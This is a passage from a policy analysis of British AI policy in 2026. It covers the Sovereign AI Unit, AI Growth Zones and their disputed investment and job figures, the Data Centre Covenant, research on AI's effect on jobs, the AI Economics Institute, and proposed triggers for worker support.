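| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million of public money | £8 million for a drug-discovery dataset, and computing time for researchers and start-ups |
| AI Growth Zones | £28.2 billion of private investment, and £5 million of public money for each zone | Five designated zones |
| Adoption by firms | £150 million for six AI and technology programmes, £40 million for robotics and manufacturing | Eight industry champions |
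| AI in NHS scanning | £21 million of public money | AI assistance with a third of chest X-rays |

The NHS fund is the cheapest programme in the table and has one of the clearest results. However, it predates Clifford's plan, which used it as an example of how to spread a successful tool. The review says AI assistance speeds up diagnosis, but does not quantify the gain for these X-rays.

Public compute is the other visible achievement. Researchers and start-ups can use Isambard-AI free of charge, and the government planned to increase supercomputer capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring 2026. Clifford assumed that the computing power AI work requires would keep growing fourfold every year, which amounts to sixteenfold in two years and about a thousandfold in five. The targeted twentyfold expansion would therefore keep pace for little more than two years. It would be fairly cheap, because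 if each pound buys eight times as much computing power by 2030, twenty times the capacity costs two and a half times as much. The expansion would give academics the reasonably up-to-date research facility they need, but it would not let Britain compete with the largest American developers.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

The fiftieth recommendation was the most interventionist. Clifford thought the leading AI companies were too far ahead for private investors alone to finance a British challenger. He therefore proposed a public unit that would make large bets on a few areas of research, and compared the approach to that of Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

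The unit could invest in a company, provide a site for its data centre, give it access to public datasets, and help it recruit staff from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the technology is governed. A start-up that needed hospital data more than cash might find this attractive.

In its first year, the Sovereign AI Unit did much less than that. It allocated public computing time, including to a Cambridge project on new materials, and expanded a fellowship for AI researchers. The £8 million in the table went to OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery. The unit's main investment phase, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, was not due to begin until April 2026, and the October Budget later gave it more money.

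Even £500 million is small compared with the cost of frontier AI. It equals less than 2% of the private investment ministers expect in the growth zones. The unit could help some young companies grow, but it could not finance a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What an AI Growth Zone offers

An AI Growth Zone is an area that can support data centres with a capacity of more than 500 megawatts. Britain's five zones are in the North East of England, Lanarkshire, north Wales, south Wales, and Culham in Oxfordshire. According to CMS's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the policy ministers set out in November 2025 aimed to remove three obstacles: slow planning decisions, long waits for an electricity grid connection, and high energy prices.

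Electricity costs and grid connections are serious obstacles for data centre developers. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), cites the Social Market Foundation's finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. Developers can also wait years for permission to connect to the grid. The government offers discounted electricity in the Scottish and north-eastern zones and gives projects in all five zones priority for connections.

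### How much investment per job?

The one-year review says the zones are "generating £28.2 billion in investment, creating more than 15,000 jobs". That is about £1.9 million of investment per job.

Despite the wording, both figures must be largely projections, because the zones had yet to move from designation to delivery. When ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025, they said it could attract up to £20 billion in investment. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT, replying to a freedom of information request from the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, described this figure as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No company had committed the money. The review does not break down the £28.2 billion by zone, so it is unclear whether the total includes that estimate.

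The jobs figure is just as hard to check, because the review does not separate permanent posts from construction work. Individual projects suggest that permanent jobs are scarce. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. Construction will temporarily employ more people.

*Back to reality on datacentres* (Black, 2026) quotes a Guardian report of a broader estimate, made by the think tank Verdant in September 2026. Verdant used staffing data for 20 British projects and comparisons with other countries, and found that existing data centres directly employ about 8.6 people per megawatt. The planned ones are much bigger and might employ as few as 1.6 per megawatt. At that rate, five zones of 500 MW each would provide 4,000 permanent jobs. If the £28.2 billion paid for those zones,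 the investment would be about £7 million per job.

Narayan told MPs that almost none of the money for the zones was public. The public funding of £5 million per zone comes to £25 million, or less than £1,700 for each of the 15,000 jobs, excluding the discounted electricity and the value of a faster grid connection. Much of the private money will go abroad. Narayan said that chips account for 70% to 75% of a data centre's value, and Britain imports them. On his figures, that leaves £7 billion to £8.5 billion of the £28.2 billion for everything else, or about £500,000 per job.

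The calculation also omits the firms that use the compute. A British drug company that finds a treatment sooner, or a start-up that gets computing time it could not otherwise afford, may create more value than the data centre's staff. Ministers are right that payroll is a poor measure of a data centre's value. But many firms could get the same benefit from a data centre abroad. The wholesaler's invoice software would work just as well on a server in Ireland. The case for building in Britain is therefore strongest where location matters, as it does for defence, sensitive health data, and protection against a shortage of compute elsewhere.

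### Narayan's strategy: secure, diversify and build

On 8 July 2026, Narayan gave the fullest account of the government's approach, at the hearing recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

He said countries must choose how much to focus on inventing frontier AI and how much on spreading its use. Britain would pick a few areas of invention and put most of its effort into adoption. It would support work in which he thought it had unusual strengths, including computer vision, mathematics, and drug and materials discovery, rather than spend large public sums on a frontier language model. This approach is considerably narrower than Clifford's hope for national champions at the frontier, and more realistic given the money available. But it depends on specialised models staying useful as general-purpose ones improve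 at the same tasks.

For chips, Narayan described a ladder with three steps:

- **Secure** enough of the chips that Britain cannot make. He said he had negotiated for 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, which he called the largest deployment in Europe.
- **Diversify** the suppliers, so that Britain does not rely on Nvidia alone. He had approached the American chip companies Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, as well as British ones.
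- **Build** British products in selected areas, especially chips for inference, which means running a model after its developers have trained it.

Narayan hoped that within three to five years Britain would stop filling its data centres with foreign chips. He named south Wales, Scotland, Yorkshire and the north of England as places that could make the chips instead. Britain has semiconductor firms in some of these areas, but the timetable looks very ambitious for a country that he said "barely features" in global data centre capacity.

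The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models "in recent weeks". He did not name the models or say how long the delay had lasted. Narayan did not dispute the claim and responded by describing his ladder.

That was only a partial answer, because the first two steps secure chips, and a British data centre full of GPUs cannot run a closed American model if its developer or the US government withholds it. It could run an open-weight model, a British one, or an American one that the developer had agreed to host there. The third step might eventually give Britain bargaining power, since American companies would be less willing to cut off a country whose products they needed. Until then, the delay lends some support to Reynolds's fear that a British safety law could cause the country to lose access to new models, though it also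 shows that access can be interrupted without such a law.

### Has adoption received the most effort?

Narayan said that most of the government's focus was on adoption, but its published budgets do not obviously match this. The review lists £190 million for programmes to help firms adopt AI, robotics and other technology, compared with £2 billion for public compute. The comparison exaggerates the difference in emphasis because hardware costs more than advice. Still, only three of Clifford's 50 recommendations dealt mainly with adoption by private firms.

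At the same hearing the small business minister, Blair McDougall, said firms' use of AI was often "quite widespread but quite shallow". Many were experimenting without knowing what they wanted from it. One MP, John Cooper, recalled hearing that a well-known company had gone to Newcastle University and simply asked for AI. McDougall said firms also feared committing to a supplier they could not leave. An earlier scheme had failed to attract enough businesses because it offered discounts on technology without enough help in choosing it.

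The government was trying to combine the two. McDougall was working with technology companies on a clearer set of offers, due by the end of the summer, and testing a "tech town" in Barnsley that brings together public and private support. A neutral adviser who could compare three invoice systems might help the wholesaler more than a new data centre would.

### American suppliers and thin local benefits

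Byrne put to Narayan a common criticism, made by the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, that American companies were among the main winners from the growth zones because they would receive cut-price electricity. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, similarly found from a mapping of the industry that American technology companies were taking it over. Much of Britain's existing capacity was also unused. Spare capacity in an ordinary data centre may not suit AI chips, but it is a reason to ask the government how it calculated the need for more.

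Narayan accepted the dependence but argued that the zones would help reduce it. He said British companies could not serve the NHS or the security services from British soil without local compute, and that much of the hardware had to come from abroad in the short term. This is a reasonable defence of some data centres, but a weaker one of giving American companies cheap power without asking for much in return.

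Critics who doubt the local benefits have evidence from the North East. EuropeanPowell, who advised Spotlight on Corruption on its report, writes that ten large data centres there already had planning permission six months before the zone was announced, and that no more were planned. By that account, ministers renamed an existing project, though a zone could still help an approved project get connected to the grid sooner. Spotlight on Corruption's report found that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Narayan told MPs that local mayors, councils and universities had developed the bids, which could be true even if companies had most of the access to ministers in London.

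The dispute over jobs reached the Commons on 9 September 2026. Ian Lavery, the Labour MP for Blyth and Ashington, said many constituents feared job losses from AI and asked Burnham to support a pause on new data centres until regulation caught up. Burnham replied that he would not "go as far as a moratorium" (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). He said data centres could attract other investment to an area over time.

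Verdant published its estimate on the same day. It expected all the planned data centres to employ 10,400 people directly, about a quarter of the 40,000 or more projected by techUK, the industry body. TechUK and the government both rejected Verdant's method. Their objection is fair if the aim is to measure all the work a project creates, since Verdant counted only permanent staff and not construction workers. But permanent jobs are the more useful measure for a town deciding whether to host a site for 30 years. The Commons Library, which has no stake in the argument, also calls the number of jobs "relatively modest" for facilities of such size and cost.

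TechUK estimates that data centres add £4.7 billion a year to the British economy, but Clark and colleagues note that the figure is based on an average from a range of international studies. Official statistics do not treat data centres as a separate industry, so the estimate is hard to check.

Ministers have been less convincing on job displacement. At the July hearing, Byrne said workers were "pretty frightened" of AI and that he had not heard any member of the Cabinet explain boldly how productivity gains would reach workers' pay packets. Kate Dearden answered that the government was developing that explanation, and pointed to workers' involvement in how employers introduce AI. The one-year review had already gone further than Clifford by promising to help workers adapt, mainly through mass AI training and the new research unit, though neither offers much to someone who has already lost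 a job.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The government's main response to local opposition came with the Budget on 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, three times the present capacity of all its data centres. The Treasury accepts that Britain will achieve this only if communities can see the benefits, so it sets five tests for developers: paying a fair share of energy costs, investing in the local area, meeting high environmental standards, creating jobs and apprenticeships, and strengthening national security.

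The Covenant is voluntary for most data centres, but "strategic" ones must meet its tests to receive extra help. This help includes planning support and, more importantly, quicker access to the grid. Ministers can reserve grid connections for these projects, and "exceptionally strategic" sites may generate their own power while they wait. Narayan chairs the ministerial group that oversees this help, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026).

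This gives the government more leverage than a voluntary code normally would. Connections are scarce and developers badly want them, so a minister could refuse to help a company that offered no apprenticeships. But this leverage is greatest before a site is connected. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for a developer that later misses a test, and the government has yet to define which data centres are strategic. Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, called the Covenant "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026).

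The environmental test is more precise than the one on jobs. Under the environmental test, a new data centre should use no more than 1.3 units of electricity in total for every unit its computers use, which an engineer can measure. Under the jobs test, developers should create well-paid local jobs that last beyond construction, provide paid apprenticeships and favour British suppliers. Bot Mutiny's summary contains no minimum number for any of these. A developer of a £10 billion campus might take on five apprentices and claim to have met the test. A published minimum linked to a site's capacity, as the Covenant links local investment to a site's size, would make such a claim easier to judge.

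Western's November answer on entry-level jobs also cited the Covenant. The Covenant can help some young people near the sites, but data centres employ too few people to make up for a national fall in junior office jobs. The apprenticeships are meant for people starting their careers. An accounts clerk in Blyth who loses her job at 45 would compete for one of the campus's 400 permanent posts, many of which are likely to need technical skills she lacks.

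## How government measures AI's effect on British jobs

The government's main account of AI's effect on British jobs is the *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, which the new AI and Future of Work Unit published on 28 January 2026. It reviews other people's research and admits that the evidence could not yet answer many of the most important policy questions. Ministers have since made the unit part of a larger institute. Researchers in Britain, France and the United States have published newer figures, but nobody has yet shown how many British jobs AI has displaced.

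### The exposure table

Using IMF estimates, the unit sorted workers into three groups according to their occupations.

| | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Advanced economies, average | 26% | 32% | 42% |

The accounts clerk is in the middle group, along with nearly a third of British workers. At the Business and Trade Committee's hearing on 8 July 2026, the Labour MP Justin Madders guessed that jobs in this group were most at risk and asked whether the government had identified the right ones. Baroness Lane-Fox, a former president of the British Chambers of Commerce, replied that she had "literally no idea" which jobs AI would augment most. She doubted anyone who claimed a clear view of the next three to five years.

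Her caution is justified, because high exposure means little at a firm that does not use AI. In mid-2025, 36% of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted AI, but only 14% of those with five to nine. In firms that had adopted it, fewer than a third of employees used it. If that share holds for large firms, no more than about one in eight of their staff worked with AI. The true figure may be higher, because employers do not know about all the AI use among their staff. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, told the same hearing that workers hide their use of AI when managers impose it.

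Exposure scores can also understate the danger. Carl-Benedikt Frey, one of the two researchers behind the 98% estimate for bookkeeping clerks, told MPs that automation often works by simplifying a whole procedure. Tasks that a machine could not do may then become unnecessary. Settling disputes with angry customers was one of the clerk's safest tasks, but there would be fewer disputes if the wholesaler and its customers moved to a shared ordering system that prevented most billing errors.

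Frey also expected some work to move abroad. If AI makes accounting easier, a firm might hire accountants in Manila instead of London. A clerk who lost her job that way would be out of work partly because of AI, although no software had taken over her tasks.

### Adverts, payrolls and workplaces

Exposure alone reveals little about AI's effect on jobs, so researchers have looked for that effect in job adverts and payrolls. The *Assessment* cites a King's College London study of British job adverts after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It found that adverts fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of extra exposure (a standard deviation measures how widely the occupations' scores are spread). The effect became statistically significant after about seven months and then grew, mostly in well-paid occupations, but adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months. A permanent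 loss of demand should not have reversed so quickly, so some firms may have paused hiring while they worked out what the technology could do.

Other results from King's look more lasting. Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that between 2021 and 2025, firms with highly exposed workforces cut total employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. Adverts for software engineers and data analysts fell most, while those for sales representatives rose slightly. These findings and the earlier one can both be true because the earlier one tracks occupations rather than firms, and adverts for an occupation could recover if less exposed firms were hiring.

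The consultancy McKinsey found a larger fall. Between 2022 and 2025, British job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations and by 21% in the least exposed. City AM's *Whitehall pledges skills drive as AI wounds UK's job market* gives software engineering, consulting and design as examples of exposed roles. The 38% is a poor measure of AI's effect because, if the 21% reflects a general downturn that hit every occupation equally, that downturn accounts for more than half of the fall in the highly exposed ones.

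The most detailed evidence about young workers comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, while experienced workers' employment stayed stable.

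The gap had grown to 19% by June 2026, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure, according to the economists' August revision, as summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026). The figure compares employment in the exposed group with employment in the less exposed group, and is not the share of young people in exposed jobs who were dismissed. If both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group with about 89, a fall of about 11. Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

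Two other studies in the *Assessment* found no clear effect. The Yale Budget Lab examined 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions, and that the share of workers in exposed occupations was stable. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used detailed records of workers and workplaces and found that adopting AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even for early adopters and heavy daily users.

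The Yale result is compatible with the payroll study, because people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Their employment could fall sharply without much change in the national mix of occupations. The Danish result is harder to reconcile. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no change in job creation or destruction at workplaces that adopted AI. Their study dates from 2025, before firms had much experience with agents, but it is a good reason not to assume that the American pattern will appear everywhere.

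### AI or interest rates?

The Yale researchers offered another explanation for weak hiring in jobs exposed to AI. American monetary policy began to tighten in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs strongly affected information, finance and professional services. Those sectors also have many exposed jobs.

A software company that borrows to expand may stop hiring junior programmers when loans become expensive. A chart of job adverts would then show the fastest fall in an occupation exposed to AI, even if the company had never used AI. British firms have also had other reasons to hire less, including higher employer national insurance contributions, a tax on their wage bills.

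Some evidence weighs against the interest-rate explanation. According to Smith, the gap among young Americans remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for exposure to interest-rate rises and remote work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. It is also unclear why higher rates would hurt 23-year-olds in jobs that AI automates but spare their older colleagues.

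However, the economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the estimates are larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their estimates that control for firms' overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. AI probably caused part of the gap, but the data are not enough to show how much.

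### British evidence from the second half of 2026

Britain's general labour market figures for autumn 2026 were mixed. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026) described a flat market with unemployment at 4.9%. Two months later the rate had fallen to 4.6%, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). But vacancies were at their lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, and a provisional estimate showed 34,000 fewer employees on payrolls in October. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) warned that changes to its survey made short-term movements less certain, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026).

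Much of the weakness was in businesses where AI is an unlikely cause. The fall in vacancies was concentrated in smaller businesses, which had been the slowest to adopt AI. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, reports that hospitality and retail had lost 140,000 jobs in a year, and the *Assessment* classes hospitality as having relatively low exposure to AI. Vigar also points to higher recruitment costs for small firms.

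The best recent British test by occupation is Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, from summer 2026, for the Centre for British Progress, a think tank. It used ONS survey data up to March 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, employment had grown by 5% to 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI, depending on the measure of exposure, and fallen by 2% to 4% in the least exposed. Almost the entire fall was in physical work such as building, machine operation, warehousing and delivery. Serôdio blames the fall on planning restrictions, energy prices and payroll costs.

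The exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT, so Serôdio does not attribute the extra office jobs to AI. The figures are more useful as evidence against mass displacement. Even the number of programmers, whose work AI has changed more than most, remained above its 2004–2019 trend, though below the peak it reached shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Within computing, cyber security jobs had roughly tripled since early 2021, while the number of web designers had fallen.

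Totals like these can hide what is happening to beginners, because a profession can grow while taking on fewer young people. The *Assessment* reports that the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024 alone. An estimate for such a small group may be unreliable, and officials said they could not attribute the fall directly to AI. In October 2026, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a split between youth hiring and total employment in France. Permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms using AI intensively was not significantly different from that at other firms.

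London may be the best place in Britain to look for the same pattern, because so many of its jobs are in law, marketing, consulting and similar services. Jaffer (2026), in *Young Londoners 'highly exposed' to risk of AI taking jobs*, reported on 30 November that London Assembly members had heard a warning about this risk.

Campaigners for faster action cite bleaker numbers. Otto writes in *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody* that since the end of 2022 unemployment has risen by nearly half a million, vacancies have fallen by more than a third and the redundancy rate has nearly doubled. Employers were unusually short of staff then because of the pandemic, so part of the change is a return to normal. The rise in redundancies still deserves attention, because a hiring freeze alone would not produce it.

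In a survey published by the think tank IPPR (2026), one worker in 25 said they had already lost a job to AI. In a British workforce of roughly 34 million, that would be more than 1.3 million people, well over twice the rise in unemployment that Otto reports. Many of them could have found other work. But employees also cannot always tell why an employer cut their jobs, so the survey is better evidence of why workers think they lost their jobs than of how many jobs AI has taken.

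The newer British data therefore support the January view that AI has not noticeably reduced total employment. Evidence about its effect on young people's hiring has grown stronger since then, but most of it comes from abroad.

### The Future of Work Unit and its six indicators

The Future of Work Unit was supposed to help the government find out sooner. It had an expert panel of business people, academics, civil society representatives and trade unionists, including Mike Clancy, the general secretary of the union Prospect. In the *Assessment* it proposed to monitor six areas:

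- the abilities of AI systems, such as how long a task an agent can complete alone, drawing on AISI's work
- the use of AI by firms and individuals
- changes in jobs, including adverts in exposed occupations and the tasks people do
- differences between regions and groups, especially between new and experienced workers
- the wider economy, including employment, wages, productivity and the tax base
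- new kinds of job.

This list was sensible because it covered each stage from a new AI ability to its effect on workers. If AI agents became better at bookkeeping and wholesalers then bought them, officials could watch for a fall in vacancies for clerks before redundancies began. But the specific measures were still under development, and publication depended on agreement across government.

Ministers soon made the system sound more advanced than it was. On 25 February the government whip Lord Leong told peers that the unit "monitors labour market impacts in real time", as Hansard's *AI* (2026) records. In July, Frey told MPs that Britain lacked the data to do this. In the February debate, the Labour peer Lord Pitkeathley also asked whether the government should test its plans against a future in which AI destroyed jobs much faster than it created them. Leong cited the plan to train 10 million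 workers and said the unit would provide evidence for a national response, but he did not say whether anyone would run such a test.

### AISI's experiment with 500 people

The unit's research arm at the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran an experiment to measure AI's effect on work more directly than by watching statistics. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes how researchers recruited 500 people online and gave them tasks designed to resemble common activities at work. They randomly chose who could use a large language model released in early 2025, so that differences between the two groups should reflect the use of AI and not the kind of people who choose to use it. AI systems marked all the answers, and people also marked a sample.

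| Activity | Change in quality with AI | Change in time taken | Change in points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | +23% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organising and planning work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | −42% | +102% |

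Across the four tasks, people with AI scored 25% more points and earned 61% more points per minute, but they did not finish significantly faster. On the points-per-minute measure, a score of 10 in five minutes equals a score of 20 in ten. That is reasonable for routine queries, but less so for work such as checking a suspect payment, where a quick but poor answer may be worth nothing.

AI helped least with planning, which required people to propose a strategy instead of finding a correct answer. The *Assessment* presented the results of its productivity studies as gains in speed, such as 59% for writing tasks. AISI's results differ somewhat, because in two of its four tasks people using AI produced better work in about the same time. A firm has less reason to cut posts if AI improves its clerks' reports than if it halves the time they take to write them.

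The trial's participants were not doing their own jobs, and AISI called the results preliminary because the sample was small. Better models have appeared since, so the gains may now be larger. AISI planned to test agents that do the tasks with very little human help, which would give better evidence of whether AI displaces workers. Even then, an experiment could measure how much of a clerk's time the software frees, but not whether the wholesaler would cut two posts or use the time to chase more late payers.

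### The AI Economics Institute

On 8 June 2026 the government absorbed the unit and its work programme into the AIEI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a joint body of the Treasury and DSIT, modelled on AISI and staffed by civil servants and outside specialists. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT and former chief economist of the IMF. A director and a chief economist support him. After Burnham abolished DSIT, the Cabinet Office took over its role in the institute.

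The institute gathers and analyses evidence, and builds models and scenarios of what might happen next. Departments decide what to do with its findings, as the institute is "not a policy-setting body".

The first function depends on linking data that different organisations hold. Job adverts don't show whether a firm uses AI, and payroll records don't show why a clerk left. If researchers could link a firm's use of AI to its payroll, they could compare two similar wholesalers, one with AI software and one without, and see which employed fewer clerks a year later. They would still need to check that the first wholesaler was not already in trouble when it bought the software, but comparing firms this way would give much better evidence than comparing occupations.

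By June, more than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, had agreed to share information about their use of AI at work. CMS's *AI and the workforce* (2026) says the government wanted aggregated information on roles, skills, employment levels and job quality. LinkedIn would continue to supply data on skills and hiring. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising close collaboration, and the government was to set up a working group with them by the end of the month. Tax records from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) could be the most valuable source, but the institute had only agreed to explore what might be available.

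The arrangement has some of the weaknesses of AISI's voluntary testing. The AI companies can see which tasks people give their models, information that no official survey can collect, but the joint statement does not commit them to sharing any particular data. They also have an interest in how the public understands AI and jobs. Large companies that volunteer may manage change better than those that don't. The institute is also likely to learn little from the sample about small firms, which accounted for most of the recent fall in vacancies.

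The second function responds to Pitkeathley's request, at least on paper. The prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)*, promises short-, medium- and long-term scenarios, including their effects on jobs and the public finances, and dashboards on AI adoption and economic effects for departments across government. The institute does not appear to have published any research by early December, though it received more money in the October Budget. Six months is a short time for a new body to negotiate access to data and complete a study, but it could publish a simple public dashboard before doing either.

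Publication is important because the government has been secretive about this subject before. When Diana Johnson was employment minister, she said in a written answer that DWP had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment. A Whitehall source told Vickers that the government had commissioned several pieces of research, none of them intended for publication. The AIEI has promised to publish only "selected analysis", so ministers could still withhold an alarming scenario.

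### Is there "little evidence"?

Andrew Western said in November that there was "little evidence" of employers replacing workers, as Fookes and Western record. This is a fair description of total employment but too narrow to guide policy, because the American and French studies suggest that AI first affects people whom firms do not hire. If a wholesaler leaves two clerks' posts empty, for example, two school-leavers lose a chance of work even though no worker has been replaced.

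Cantwell-Corn told MPs in July that British Gas was about to make 500 call-centre workers redundant because customers were using AI chatbots to serve themselves. The remaining staff had to handle the angriest and most difficult callers. Five hundred redundancies would not show up in national statistics, but they show that a firm can replace workers before economists agree about causes.

Catherine Fookes, the MP who had prompted the "little evidence" answer, then asked how DWP was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. Western's reply of 30 November, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), listed most of the same programmes as his answer two weeks earlier. He did not say which figures officials were watching or what change in them would lead the government to act.

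Ministers have a reasonable argument for waiting. Expensive help for office workers could be wasted if the real problem is the cost of employing people in pubs and small shops. Forecasts offer little guidance, since IPPR's scenarios range from eight million lost jobs to none. Retraining people too soon could also send them into occupations that AI changes next.

Powell, who works at IPPR, accepts part of this argument in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, but describes a "timing trap" in which governments cannot realistically make major spending changes before the effects arrive. By the time clear data exist, many people may be out of work and tax revenues may have fallen. Powell therefore wants ministers to plan for several outcomes now.

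Official statistics are slow, so the government could respond too late to job losses caused by AI. Serôdio's study appeared in the summer but used data that ended in March. If new AI agents displaced clerks quickly, officials might need two quarters to notice the change, another to decide it was lasting, and many more months to design a programme. Those clerks would have been unemployed for a year or more before help arrived.

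Cantwell-Corn suggested a "no-regrets framework" of measures that would be worthwhile whatever AI does. His main example was workplace skills, because he said British private firms invest less in them than firms in any other OECD country. He and Lane-Fox both warned of "analysis paralysis". Their approach suits inexpensive measures, but a chancellor could not use it to decide when to spend billions on support that Britain might not need.

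### What a trigger for action would look like

Government could avoid the timing trap by deciding in advance what evidence will lead to what action. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes this for the United States. Once disruption from AI passed defined thresholds, support would automatically expand through cash, training and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone moves to a lower-paid job. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the disruption as manageable, but the design is worth considering on its merits.

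A usable trigger would need a measure, a threshold, a period long enough to rule out a blip, an action that departments had already prepared, and a rule for ending it. In an invented British example, officials compare payroll employment among under-25s in the most exposed occupations with employment among under-25s elsewhere. If the first group stays more than 5% behind for two consecutive quarters, DWP opens a prepared programme of hiring and retraining support. The programme closes to new applicants once the gap has stayed below 3% for a year. Suppose the employment index for both groups starts at 100 and, after a year, is 91 for the exposed group and 98 for the other. The exposed group is then about 7% behind, so if the gap persists for another quarter, the programme starts without a new debate in Cabinet.

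The choice of measure would largely determine the result, as three invented thresholds show when applied to past data.

| Possible trigger | Would it have been met? |
|---|---|
| Adverts fall by at least 10 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed | Yes, on McKinsey's British figures for 2022 to 2025 |
| Total employment falls in the most exposed occupations | No, on Serôdio's British figures up to March 2026 |
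| Young people's employment in exposed jobs falls at least 10% behind that of their peers | Yes in the United States, on the figures that Smith summarises |

If the government had relied on job adverts, it would have launched a programme while exposed occupations were still growing. Total employment figures would have hidden any problem among young people. The third measure seems best for detecting an early fall in hiring, but Britain would probably need the HMRC data to calculate it reliably. Until those data are available, ministers could require two different measures to show the same result before they spend much money.

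Older workers would need a separate trigger based on redundancies. In the Tony Blair Institute's most likely scenario, which Vickers reports, AI-related redundancies peak at close to 100,000 a year around 2040. In its most damaging scenario, they reach 274,000 a year in the mid-2030s. A threshold of 50,000 a year above the normal level would give ministers a warning well before either peak. Some triggers need no statistics. Madders asked whether the government was prepared for driverless cars to displace drivers, and Cantwell-Corn said London had 100,000 private hire drivers. A decision to license driverless taxis across the city could itself start a programme for those drivers.

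A trigger that depends on proving AI was the cause could keep workers from getting support. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against limiting support to displacement in particular industries. It compares this approach to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a former American scheme for workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade, whose restrictive eligibility rules kept people from getting help. A clerk would face a similar difficulty if she had to prove that she lost her job because of software and not interest rates.

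The government could avoid most of that problem by using evidence about AI-exposed occupations to decide when to start a programme, then letting anyone made redundant in the affected occupations join, whatever the reason. Some money would go to people who lost their jobs because of an ordinary downturn, but this is a fairly minor drawback, since they would also need work. The cause of redundancies matters more for other decisions, such as whether to tax AI companies or slow AI adoption.

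The Treasury would probably resist any rule that committed it to spending on the basis of an uncertain survey. A weaker rule could require an explanation instead, as Britain already does with inflation. When inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write to the chancellor to explain why and what the Bank will do about it. A similar rule could require the employment minister to publish a response within a month whenever the AIEI reported that a threshold had been passed. It would cost almost nothing and make bad news harder to ignore.

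The Future of Work Unit's original remit could have led to such a system. When the unit launched, ministers said it would give timely advice on "when new policies should be implemented", according to Civil Service World. The AIEI's published mandate contains no equivalent duty.

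## Free AI training for 10 million workers

Adam Cantwell-Corn's main example of a measure Britain would not regret was improving skills at work. Ministers' largest promise to workers also concerns training. AI Skills Boost, a joint government and industry programme, aims to teach 10 million people in Britain to use AI by 2030.

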